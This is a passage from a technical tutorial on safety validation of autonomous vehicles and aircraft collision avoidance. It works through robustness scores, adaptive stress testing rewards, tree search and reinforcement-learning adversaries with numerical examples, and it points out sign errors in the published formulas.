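where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. Reading from the inside, the bracket describes a near mid-air collision, $\neg$ says that it is not happening, and $\Box$ says that this holds at every moment of the run. Being close in one direction is allowed as long as the aircraft are far enough apart in the other.

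### Computing robustness by hand

The formula gives only a yes or a no, and an adversary that hears "no failure" after every run has little to go on. Robustness turns the answer into a number. VALU3S's *Test oracle observation at runtime*, from a European research project on validation, explains the idea with the statement $x \geq 5$ when $x$ is 2. The statement is false, but one can also ask how far it is from being true, and the answer is 3. A few rules extend this to any formula:

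- The robustness of $x \geq c$ is $x - c$, and that of $x < c$ is $c - x$.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For the aircraft, the bracket has robustness $\min(500 - d_h,\ 100 - d_v)$. Changing the sign turns this into $\max(d_h - 500,\ d_v - 100)$, and "always" takes the smallest value over the run:

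$$\rho(\mathbf{s}, \psi) = \min_t\, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

Here is an invented encounter, with distances in feet.

| Time | $d_h$ | $d_v$ | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1 s | 1,200 | 220 | 700 | 120 | 700 |
| 2 s | 600 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 s | 400 | 130 | −100 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 s | 900 | 90 | 400 | −10 | 400 |

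The smallest number in the last column is 30, so the run satisfies the rule with 30 feet to spare. At 3 seconds the aircraft are too close horizontally, and only their vertical separation satisfies the rule. At 4 seconds the reverse is true. If the vertical distance at 3 seconds had been 80 feet, that row would have given −20, and the run would have been a failure.

The calculation uses only the moments that the simulator records. Two aircraft that pass directly over each other at a closing speed of 600 feet per second are within 500 feet horizontally for less than two seconds, so a simulator that records positions every five seconds could miss the whole event.

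Papers also differ in where they set the threshold and in whether higher or lower scores mean danger. Sakano and colleagues treat a value of exactly 0 as satisfying the rule. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) counts a run as a failure when its robustness is at or below a chosen threshold. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses a score that rises towards failure. A tester who combines code from one of the last two papers with a threshold from the other can end up searching for the safest runs.

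### Miss distance

A simpler cost function is the *miss distance*, the closest that two vehicles or aircraft come to each other. In the encounter above, this is $\sqrt{400^2 + 130^2}$, or about 421 feet, at 3 seconds.

Miss distance and robustness can rank two runs in opposite order. Suppose one aircraft passes 150 feet above another and 50 feet away horizontally. The miss distance is 158 feet and the robustness is 50, so the run is safe. In a second encounter, the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically at their closest point. The miss distance is 459 feet, but the robustness is −10, so the run is a failure. Corso and colleagues require a cost function to have a threshold $\epsilon$ such that $c(\mathbf{x}) \geq \epsilon$ exactly when the run is safe. No threshold on miss distance meets this requirement here, because the safe run has the smaller miss distance.

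This matters less if the simulator reports failures separately, as it did for Lee and colleagues. The search then uses miss distance only to rank runs that ended safely, so a poor ranking may slow the search but cannot mislabel a run. Miss distance works well when failure means contact, as with the vehicle and its obstacle.

### Why robustness can be hard to minimise

Because robustness is calculated from minima and maxima, one quantity at one moment determines its value. In the encounter above, that quantity is the vertical distance at 3 seconds. If the adversary brings the aircraft 40 feet closer vertically at 2 seconds and changes nothing else, the robustness is still 30. The change may be a step towards a collision, but an optimiser that receives only the robustness value can't detect it. Robustness is also non-smooth, because the deciding quantity can switch from one row or column of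 the table to another as the disturbances change gradually. The slope jumps when this happens, which causes difficulty for optimisers that rely on slopes.

Corso and colleagues list some remedies. Leung and others (2020) replace the minima and maxima with smooth approximations. Akazaki and others (2018) minimise $-\exp(-\rho)$, which is close to 0 for very safe runs and falls steeply once a run violates the rule. The units must be chosen carefully, though, because with distances in feet, robustness values of 30 and 100 both give practically 0.

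Units cause a more basic problem when a formula combines quantities of different sizes. Horizontal distances between aircraft run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, so the horizontal term usually decides the maximum when the aircraft are far apart. Dividing each distance by its own limit instead gives $\max(d_h/500 - 1,\ d_v/100 - 1)$, and the encounter above then has a robustness of 0.3. A run whose closest point is 600 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically has a robustness of 100 in feet, so it looks much safer than that encounter. After rescaling, its robustness is 0.2 and it looks slightly more dangerous. Rescaling never turns a safe run into a failure, but it changes which safe runs the search tries to make worse.

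The usual advice is to normalise each variable by its range, but the tester may not know that range in advance. Zhang and others (2019) avoid the need for a common scale by computing a separate robustness for each variable. They use a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose which robustness to minimise next, and it increasingly favours those that have given the best results so far.

The same difficulty arises between formulas. Sakano and colleagues warn that robustness values for different rules aren't comparable, and they interpret each rule separately. Yet they also propose a single safety score that sums the rules, weighted by importance. The weights then have to put different units, such as feet and seconds, on a common scale as well as express priorities.

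### Three goals, worked out for the vehicle

With failure defined, the tester can give the adversary a goal. Corso and colleagues distinguish three.

Falsification looks for any disturbance trajectory that causes a failure:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

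$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often failures happen. Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the average is over disturbance trajectories drawn from the disturbance model:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

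The vehicle is simple enough that we can answer all three questions exactly. Its sensor errors of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Six disturbance trajectories end in a collision.

| Disturbance trajectory | Probability | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00081 | 81% |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0.00009 | 9% |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0.000081 | 8.1% |
| (1, 2, 2) | 0.000009 | 0.9% |
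| (2, 1, 2) | 0.000009 | 0.9% |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

Any row is enough for falsification, including the last. The most likely failure is (0, 1, 2). The six probabilities add up to 0.001, so the vehicle hits the obstacle once in 1,000 runs. Multiplying the probability that the second error is at least 1 (0.1) by the probability that the third error is 2 (0.01) gives the same number more quickly.

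These answers depend heavily on the definition of failure. Suppose the tester keeps the same vehicle and sensor but decides that stopping one cell from the obstacle is too close. A run then fails whenever the second error is at least 1, so 18 of the 27 trajectories are failures and the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The most likely failure becomes (0, 1, 0), a single small error with a probability of 0.0729.

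### The failure distribution

The last column of the table is the *failure distribution*. It restricts the disturbance model to failing trajectories and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

The failure distribution describes what failures look like, which neither a single example nor the failure probability can do. It is also the ideal distribution to sample from when estimating the failure probability, but its formula includes that unknown probability.

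Delecki and colleagues define the failure distribution over state trajectories instead. All six of the vehicle's failing disturbance trajectories produce the same motion, so the six entries in the distribution over disturbances become a single entry in the distribution over states, with a share of 100 per cent. An engineer repairing the sensor needs the distribution over disturbances, while someone designing a bumper can use the one over states.

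In the vehicle example, the most-likely failure accounts for most of the failure distribution, but in longer runs it usually won't. Suppose the simulator recorded 20 more sensor readings after the collision, each with a 0.9 probability of no error. The most-likely failure would then be (0, 1, 2) followed by 20 zeros. Its share would fall from 81 per cent to about 10 even though the crash is the same, so a small share doesn't mean that a failure is unrepresentative.

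A more serious problem is that failures can come in separate groups. Delecki and colleagues give the example of a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, where any value above 5 or below −5 is a failure. The two groups are equally likely, but a search for the most likely failure will settle near either 5 or −5 and may never report the other group. They describe this as a general drawback of methods that look for a single failure.

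For realistic systems, nobody can write down the failure distribution exactly, so researchers draw samples from it. Delecki and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition for failure with a narrow bell curve in the distance to failure, which gives the sampling algorithm feedback as runs get closer to failing. They found that variances from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well in their tests, but the right width depends on the units. If the vehicle's distance to failure is measured in cells, a variance of 0.1 makes about two in five samples near misses, in which the vehicle stops one cell short. With a variance of 0.01, there are practically none.

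### Putting likelihood into the cost function

An optimiser that looks for the most-likely failure has to balance two aims, since it must reach a failure and also keep the disturbances probable. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes two ways to combine them. Ideally, the cost is the ordinary cost function $c(\mathbf{x})$ while the run is safe and $-p(\mathbf{x})$ once it fails. In practice, subtracting a likelihood term everywhere may be easier to optimise:

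$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\, p(\mathbf{x})$$

For the vehicle, let $c$ be the smallest gap in the run, so $c = 0$ in a collision. The piecewise version then works without adjustment. It gives safe runs a value of 1 or 2 and failures a value slightly less than 0, and the run (0, 1, 2) has the lowest value.

The version with $\lambda$ works only if $\lambda$ is small enough. The run with no errors has a probability of 0.729 and a cost of $2 - 0.729\lambda$, while the most likely failure has a cost of $-0.00081\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7, the run with no errors has the lower cost, and the optimiser returns a run in which the vehicle parks safely. Smaller values avoid this, but with $\lambda = 1$ the most and least likely failures differ in cost by only 0.0008, so an optimiser could easily stop at a less likely failure.

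Corso and Kochenderfer used a third version in their search for short descriptions of failures. Their cost is $-p(\mathbf{x})$ for a failing run and 0 for a safe one. A safe run therefore never scores better than a failure, but a near miss scores the same as every other safe run.

### Deriving the adaptive stress testing reward

Adaptive stress testing builds the same balance into a reward for each time step, because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards along a run. Lee and colleagues start from the most-likely failure, which maximises a product of probabilities:

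$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_T}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. The adversary can therefore receive $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, and maximising the sum maximises the product. The requirement to end in failure becomes a payment at the end of the run. A failure earns a bonus $R_E$, and a harmless end costs the miss distance $d$:

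$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The miss distance gives the adversary something to improve before it has found its first failure. All near-collisions receive the same bonus, however close the aircraft came, so their scores differ only by how likely they are.

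For the vehicle, $d$ is the smallest gap in the run, and all three sensor errors count even if the vehicle has already parked. The best run of each kind then scores as follows.

| Disturbance trajectory | Result | Sum of log-likelihoods | Payment at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | parks at gap 2 | −0.32 | −2 | −2.32 |
| (0, 1, 0) | parks at gap 1 | −2.62 | −1 | −3.62 |
| (0, 1, 2) | collision | −7.12 | $R_E$ | $R_E$ − 7.12 |

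The collision has the highest total only if $R_E$ is greater than $\ln(0.729 / 0.00081) - 2 = \ln 900 - 2$, or about 4.8. With a smaller bonus, the adversary does best by leaving the sensor alone, and the search finds no failure. Small choices shift the threshold. For example, if the simulation stops as soon as the vehicle parks, the probability of the run with no errors has one fewer factor of 0.9, and the bonus must exceed $\ln 1000 - 2$, or about 4.9.

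#### An error in the published derivation

Lee and colleagues go on to argue that maximising the total reward also maximises the original objective. For a failing run, their last step changes

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E \quad\text{into}\quad \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E$$

and the penalty $-d$ for a safe run likewise stays as it was. They justify this by the convexity of the logarithm. (The logarithm is in fact concave, and the property they need is that it is increasing.) Taking the logarithm of a whole objective preserves the ranking of the runs. Replacing one term of a sum by its logarithm does not.

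The difference is clear with a bonus of 0, which the definition permits because $R_E$ only has to be non-negative. With the product, the run with no errors scores 0.729 − 2, or −1.27, the run (0, 1, 0) scores −0.93, and the collision scores highest at 0.00081. With the sum of logarithms, the totals are those in the table, and the run with no errors scores highest by a wide margin. The two objectives select different trajectories for any bonus from 0 up to about 4.8.

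A correct version converts the entire total back from logarithms, so a failing run scores $p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{R_E}$ and a safe one scores $p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{-d}$. The bonus now multiplies the probability of every failing run by $e^{R_E}$. For the vehicle, this factor has to be at least 122 for the collision to score higher than normal driving.

The method still works despite the mistake, because Lee and colleagues also require the difference between $R_E$ and $-d$ to be "sufficiently large". This condition is essential, though their derivation makes it look like a detail. It is also hard to check beforehand, since the bonus has to outweigh the improbability of a failure that nobody has found yet. When disturbances have discrete probabilities, a safe run cannot score above 0, so a bonus above $-\ln p(\mathbf{x}^*)$ is always enough, where $\mathbf{x}^*$ is the most likely failure. For a failure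 with a probability of one in a billion, this threshold is about 21.

Other papers on the method avoid the problem with very large penalties. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) give a collision a reward of 0. A run without a collision gets −10,000, minus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The collisions they found had total rewards between −1.7 and −161, so the penalty was easily large enough. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists an infinite penalty for the aircraft problem, which has to be a large finite number in a program.

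#### Replacing the likelihood with a distance

Koren and colleagues also replaced the log-likelihood, using a reward of $-\log(1 + M)$ at each step. The *Mahalanobis distance* $M$ measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one in units of its usual spread. They describe it as a proxy for probability, but it can rank failures differently from the log-likelihood.

Suppose one failure needs a single disturbance two standard deviations from the mean, and another needs two disturbances of one standard deviation each. Under the Gaussian disturbance model, the second is about 2.7 times as likely. The proxy gives the first a total of −1.10 and the second −1.39, so it ranks the less likely failure higher.

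The proxy also penalizes tiny disturbances heavily. An error of 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps lowers the true log-likelihood by 0.5 and the proxy by 9.5. Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms and attributed much of the difference in their scores to small sensor errors that one algorithm left in. In one scenario, that algorithm scored −131 and would have scored −71 without the errors. Some of that gap probably comes from the proxy itself.

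#### Minus signs to check before copying a formula

The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a cost version of the adaptive stress testing reward. It assigns a cost of 0 to a failure, $\lambda$ to a run that ends without one, and $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ to every other step. That last term has the sign of a reward and should be $-\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. As printed, a search that minimises cost would favour the least likely disturbances. Among the vehicle's failures, (0, 1, 2) would have a cost of −7.1 and (2, 2, 2) a cost of −13.8, so the search would select (2, 2, 2), the rarest of the six.

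*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* has a similar error in the other direction. It subtracts a function $g$ from the reward and recommends making $g$ proportional to $\log P$, which would reward unlikely disturbances. Its crosswalk example gives the penalties as negative numbers, although the formula already subtracts them. These are almost certainly printing errors, since the surrounding text in both papers describes the intended reward correctly. A programmer can catch them by scoring one likely and one unlikely failure and checking that the likely one gets the higher reward.

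### When the system is not to blame

An adversary that maximises this reward can still find failures of little use to an engineer. Koren and colleagues tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk while the adversary controlled a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. In one scenario, where the pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, the search found a collision in which the pedestrian turns and walks into the car's path. The researchers blamed the pedestrian and saw nothing to change in the car.

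The result was more useful when the pedestrian started 4 metres away. The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead and the car hit them, because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues blamed the car and suggested that it should also watch the area beyond the kerb. The adversary had to do very little to cause this collision, and its total was −1.7, compared with −62 for the first.

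One group of researchers defined failure as any collision, whether or not the car was responsible. They then proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, which requires a formal model of responsibility.

In the reward-augmentation paper, Corso and colleagues tried this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and others published in 2017. The rules use road users' speeds, braking abilities and response times to define a safe distance between them. In a dangerous situation, each road user must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough, and one that doesn't is responsible for the crash. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. They then trained one adversary with the original reward and one with the new one,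 and drew 1,000 disturbance trajectories from each.

With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. In a typical one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. One example shows the car failing to stop for a pedestrian who has walked out in front of it, because sensor errors misled it. (As printed, the new reward subtracts the improper fraction when a run ends without a failure, which would discourage the very behaviour the adversary is meant to find. The accompanying explanation implies the opposite sign.)

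They also tried a remedy that does not involve blame, in which a failure earns a larger bonus the more its path differs from those of failures already found. The test had two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. Each search returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With a bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
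| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

All 25 failures under the original reward were versions of one event, in which the lead car has stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian runs towards it. With the bonus, 10 of the 25 failures revealed possible weaknesses in the driving policy. This is one comparison in one scenario, so the exact numbers could be partly luck, but going from 0 to 10 is a large change. However, the bonus can outweigh the likelihood terms, so the search no longer looks strictly for the most likely failure. The bonus also compares only paths, so it cannot distinguish two collisions that follow the same path for different reasons.

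Other remedies change the pedestrian's behaviour. Qin and others' traffic-law penalties discourage the adversary from using disturbances that break the rules, whatever the car does. A better disturbance model could have much the same effect without a rule. In Koren and colleagues' model, the pedestrian's acceleration has the same distribution wherever the car is, so walking into a stopped car is as likely as making the same movements on an empty road. They acknowledge that a realistic model might depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention. Real people usually notice a car in front of them, and a model that included this would make many of the useless failures improbable.

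Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to run two simulators side by side and look for cases in which the system under test fails but a baseline system does not. They developed this mainly to compare versions of a product, but it also shows that a failure was avoidable, because the baseline got through the same encounter safely. If both systems fail, the failure may still have been avoidable, since they may share a fault.

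#### Whether blame filters hide real faults

A filter that discards collisions can also discard evidence of design mistakes. Corso and colleagues note that RSS can classify the car's behaviour as improper only when a collision is already imminent. With their settings, which include a response time of zero, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second must keep about 9 metres from a stationary obstacle. A response time of one second would increase that distance to about 22 metres. Nothing the car does before it reaches that distance counts as improper, so RSS would classify a car that approaches a busy crosswalk too fast and then brakes as hard as the rules require as having responded properly.

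Their own demonstration of the rules comes close to this. The car brakes hard, but the pedestrian still hits its front corner, and RSS classifies the car's behaviour as proper at every time step. The pedestrian may well have been at fault. But in much the same scenario, Koren and colleagues' car braked late because it ignored people at the kerb. If that also happened here, the filter would discard a collision that should lead to a repair.

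Blame also depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. In all six of the vehicle's collisions, the controller follows its rule correctly and the sensor is wrong. A filter that checked only the controller's decisions would discard all six collisions, and the vehicle would still crash once in 1,000 runs.

But an unfiltered search hides faults too. The 25 collisions with a stopped car contained no sign that the second car was following too closely, and an engineer reading them would have learned nothing about the driving policy. Search time is limited, so runs spent on unavoidable collisions leave fewer for finding avoidable ones.

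That is a good reason to steer the search, but a weaker reason to delete what it finds. The bonus for different paths uncovered faults without anyone deciding who was responsible. If a tester wants to assign blame, it is safer to do so afterwards, by labelling each failure, so that an engineer can still examine the collisions for which the rules excuse the car. If unavoidable collisions then make up nearly all the results, the tester can run a second search with the filter in the reward and keep both sets of results.

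## When the adversary sees the state during a run

If the simulator reveals its state at every step, the adversary can see what the system has done before choosing the next disturbance. An adversary that works this way is *closed-loop*, while an *open-loop* adversary fixes the whole disturbance trajectory before the run starts. Closed-loop search requires more of the simulator and sometimes finds no failures that open-loop search would have missed.

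### The adversary's decision problem

Lee and colleagues write the closed-loop problem as a *Markov decision process*, in which a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process assumes the Markov property. For the adversary, the parts are as follows.

- The state is the full simulator state $s_t$.
- The action is the disturbance $x_t$.
- The transition is one step of the whole simulation, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$.
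- The reward is the adaptive stress testing reward, with its bonus for a failure and its log-likelihood at each step.

The system under test has no entry of its own. Its fixed decision rule is part of the transition, so the adversary faces the braking rule in the same way that it faces friction. (If the system were learning too, the problem would become a game.)

Markov decision processes usually also have a discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Lee and colleagues set it to 1, because with a smaller value the penalty for an unlikely disturbance would shrink the later it came. Reinforcement learning terms can confuse a reader who moves between papers, because the "agent" is the adversary, the "environment" is everything else, including the system under test, and $a$ often means the disturbance.

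A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives a disturbance for every state, $x_t = \pi(s_t)$. For the vehicle with the faulty range sensor, the best policy applies no error while the gap is 3 or more, an error of 1 at a gap of 2, and an error of 2 at a gap of 1.

We can derive this policy by working backwards. Let $V(s)$ be the probability of the most likely failure from state $s$, assuming enough steps remain. It is 1 once the vehicle has hit the obstacle, 0 once it has parked, and otherwise

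$$V(s) = \max_x\; p(x \mid s)\, V(f(s, x)).$$

At a gap of 1, only an error of 2 keeps the vehicle moving, so $V = 0.01$. At a gap of 2, an error of 1 is enough, so $V = 0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.0009$. At a gap of 3, no error is needed, so $V = 0.9 \times 0.0009 = 0.00081$, and at a gap of 4, $V = 0.9 \times 0.00081 = 0.000729$. Because each value reuses the one before it, the calculation covers only 12 combinations of gap and error, whereas a four-step run has 81 disturbance trajectories. The saving grows quickly with the length of the run.

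### When seeing the state changes the answer

If the starting state is known and the disturbances are the only source of variation, a closed-loop adversary can do no better than an open-loop one, because replaying the disturbances it chose during a run reproduces that run. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016), a paper on control theory, makes the same observation about deterministic control problems. Seeing the state may still make the search more efficient, but it cannot produce a more likely failure.

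The equivalence no longer holds when something else is random. As *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) explains, a fixed list of decisions does not then determine a single path. Suppose the vehicle's run lasts four steps and the starting gap is either 3 or 4, but the open-loop adversary isn't told which. The adversary has to submit one list of errors that causes a collision in both cases.

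The closed-loop adversary sees the gap and follows its policy. From a gap of 3, it causes a collision with errors (0, 1, 2), which have a likelihood of 0.00081. From a gap of 4, it causes one with errors (0, 0, 1, 2), which have a likelihood of 0.000729. Both likelihoods are counted only up to the collision.

A collision from a gap of 3 requires a second error of at least 1 and a third error of 2. A collision from a gap of 4 requires a third error of at least 1 and a fourth error of 2. The open-loop adversary's most likely list that satisfies both is (0, 1, 2, 2). From a gap of 3, the collision comes at the third step, so the likelihood is 0.00081, the same as for the closed-loop adversary. From a gap of 4, the likelihood is only 0.0000081, ninety times lower than for the closed-loop adversary, because the list has an error of 1 where 0 would have been enough (a factor of 10) and an error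 of 2 where 1 would have been enough (a factor of 9).

A tester who can set the starting gap can avoid this by running a separate open-loop search for each gap. Randomness during the run is harder to avoid. Suppose the gap is known to be 3 but the wheels sometimes slip. After a slip at the first step, the vehicle is still at 3 with three steps left, and the closed-loop adversary continues with 0, 1, 2. The list (0, 1, 2, 2) also ends in a collision, with the same ninetyfold penalty, but the tester cannot prepare a separate list for this case because the slip happens after the list is fixed.

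### Growing a tree through the state space

One way to use the state is to treat the search for a failure as route planning, with disturbances as the steering. The *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) comes from robotics, where planners use it to find paths around obstacles. The tree's nodes are simulator states, and its root is the starting state. Corso and colleagues describe the basic loop:

1. Draw a random state from the state space as a temporary goal.
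2. Find the node in the tree that is nearest to this goal.
3. Look for a disturbance that would move the simulation from that node towards the goal. With a black box, this usually means trying several disturbances and keeping the one that gets closest.
4. Simulate one step with that disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree as a child of the node.
5. Stop if the tree has reached a failure. Otherwise draw a new goal.

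For the vehicle, the root is (3, driving). Suppose the first goal has a gap of 1. Any error makes the vehicle advance, so the tree gains a node at a gap of 2. If the next goal has a gap of 0, this new node is the nearest. An error of 0 would park the vehicle at a gap of 2, while an error of 1 or 2 takes it to a gap of 1. Another goal at 0 then leads to the collision. The errors along the branch form a failing trajectory, but the procedure does not favour (0, 1, 2) over (2, 2, 2). The basic tree is therefore a method for falsification. The RRT* variant considers cost when it picks the node to extend, so it can take likelihood into account.

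*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* notes that methods that grow a tree of partial runs can test only safety properties, because they check the requirement on each partial run as soon as they extend it. It also finds them poorly suited to testing different environments, since the environment is fixed before the tree starts to grow. It instead proposes a tree in which each node holds a complete test, consisting of an environment and the run it produced. To extend a node, the method makes a local change to the environment and simulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

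#### What the simulator must offer

The tester has to be able to extend the tree from any node, so the simulator must be able to load a chosen state. If it can't, the tester can replay the disturbances from the root, provided that the same disturbances always give the same run. Replay is slower, because a single branch of 50 steps takes 50 simulation steps if the simulator can load states, but 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 if every extension starts from the root. The tester also still has to read the state, because the second step of the loop compares distances between states, which is why Lee and colleagues rule out random trees for simulators with hidden state.

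#### How a tree gets stuck

Kim, Esposito and Kumar (2005) identified the main difference between testing and ordinary route planning. A robot's motors can usually take it almost anywhere, but disturbances have only limited influence over a system that is also making its own decisions. The reachable states are therefore a small part of the state space, and most random goals can't be reached.

The vehicle shows the effect. Suppose the algorithm draws goals with gaps from 0 to 10. Seven of the eleven values lie behind the starting point, and the vehicle cannot reverse. Each of those goals selects the root, and the only state the simulator can return from there is a gap of 2, which is soon in the tree already. Kim and colleagues add a penalty to the distance of any node that has failed to produce something new, so that the algorithm tries other nodes. They also adjust how widely it scatters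 its goals according to how often the tree manages to grow towards them. (The survey prints this test with the inequality reversed, so that a step away from the goal counts as a success.)

The distance measure can make the tree grow in unhelpful directions even inside the reachable set. The states (2, driving) and (2, parked) have the same gap, so a measure based on position gives them the same distance to a collision, but no disturbance can move the parked vehicle. A realistic simulator's state mixes metres, degrees, speeds and the contents of software memory, and Lee and colleagues see no clear way to choose a distance over it.

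The tester can look for signs of a stuck tree by tracking how much of the state space the nodes cover and how much each new node adds. If coverage stops growing, the tree has either filled the reachable states or got stuck, and the coverage curve looks the same in both cases. A sensible check is to run the search again with a different distance measure. When runs are long, the tree may also need a prohibitive number of nodes before any branch is deep enough to reach a failure.

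### Learning a disturbance policy

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy instead of a path. When the disturbances are continuous, the policy is commonly a neural network that takes the state and returns the mean and spread of a distribution over disturbances. To train the network, the algorithm simulates a batch of runs, drawing each disturbance from the network's current distribution. For each step, it adds up the rewards from there to the end of the run and compares the sum with its estimate for that state. It then adjusts the network so that disturbances that led to higher sums than estimated become more probable, and runs the next batch.

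Because the results of a batch are noisy, one large update can ruin a policy that was working. The popular algorithm *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. When there are only a few possible disturbances, as with the vehicle's sensor, *Q-learning* is an alternative. It estimates the total future reward of each disturbance in each state, much like the calculation of $V$ above, but from sampled runs.

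These algorithms need much less from the simulator than tree search does. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists three functions, which reset the simulator, advance it by a step, and report whether the run has ended. The policy must also receive the state, but the simulator never has to load one. Random events outside the adversary's control are not a problem, because the algorithm averages over many runs.

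Testers can also reuse a trained policy after the test that produced it, whereas a list of disturbances that made one version of a system fail might have no effect on the next version. Sitorus and colleagues report that their policy for steering other ships works across different encounters and can be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance software.

#### How a learned policy fails

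The clearest sign of trouble is that no run ends in failure. If the vehicle's untrained policy draws errors from the disturbance model, one run in 1,000 ends in a collision, so a few thousand runs give the algorithm a few failures to learn from. If the probability of failure were one in a billion, those runs would include none, and the algorithm could learn only from the miss distance.

A policy that finds a failure may not have found the most likely one. The total reward rises and then levels off whether the policy has reached the most likely failure or a less likely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* warns of this problem, which it calls local convergence, and Corso and colleagues describe the training procedures as sometimes brittle. The obvious precaution is to train several times from different random starts. If the answers differ, at least some are wrong, but agreement doesn't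 prove that they are right.

An adversary may also earn its reward by driving in ways that no real driver would. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving policies, discards collisions that depend on unrealistically close or physically implausible manoeuvres by the adversary's car. After training the adversary, it uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and mutating them, to search for starting conditions. The aim is to find conditions in which replaying the adversary's learned behaviour leads to a valid failure. With the same budget of test runs, this found about 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the learned adversary alone. The tests used two driving policies in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. Still, it suggests that many of the failures a learned adversary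 misses can be found by changing where the run starts, without changing how the adversary behaves afterwards.

### Seeing part of the state

Many simulators reveal only partial information about the state. The adversary's task is then a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations by the adversary (not the system under test) and the probability of each given the state.

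In the four-step example with a hidden starting gap, suppose the adversary sees each sensor reading after the controller has acted on it. The adversary adds no error at the first step, so the first reading equals the starting gap. If that reading is 3, the gap is now 2, and the adversary adds an error of 1 to make the second reading 3. If the first reading is 4, the gap is now 3, and the adversary again adds no error, so the second reading is also 3.

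At the third step, the latest reading is 3 in both cases. But the gap is 1 in the first case, so the adversary needs an error of 2, and 2 in the second, so it needs an error of 1. An adversary that acts only on the latest reading and the time has to choose the same error in both cases. An adversary that also remembers its own last error can subtract it from the reading to get the exact gap.

| What the adversary uses | Likelihood from gap 3 | Likelihood from gap 4 |
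|---|---|---|
| The gap itself | 0.00081 | 0.000729 |
| All readings and its own past errors | 0.00081 | 0.000729 |
| The latest reading and the time | 0.00081 | 0.000081 |
| Only whether the vehicle moved | 0.00081 | 0.0000081 |

(Each row shows the best result from gap 4 that keeps the likelihood from gap 3 at its maximum.)

The last row is no better than the open-loop list, even with perfect memory. The adversary could learn the starting gap by making no error at the second step, because the vehicle then parks if the gap started at 3 and keeps going if it started at 4. But once the vehicle has parked, it can no longer collide. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies this kind of problem in control theory, where the best policy may have to account for how actions affect later observations.

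In principle, the adversary can condense its history into a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. But updating a belief requires the simulator's transition probabilities, which a black box doesn't provide. Sitorus and colleagues found two practical substitutes in the literature: a tree search that identifies each situation by the history that led to it, and a *recurrent* neural network, which carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns during training what to keep in them. They chose a recurrent version of PPO for the ship tests.

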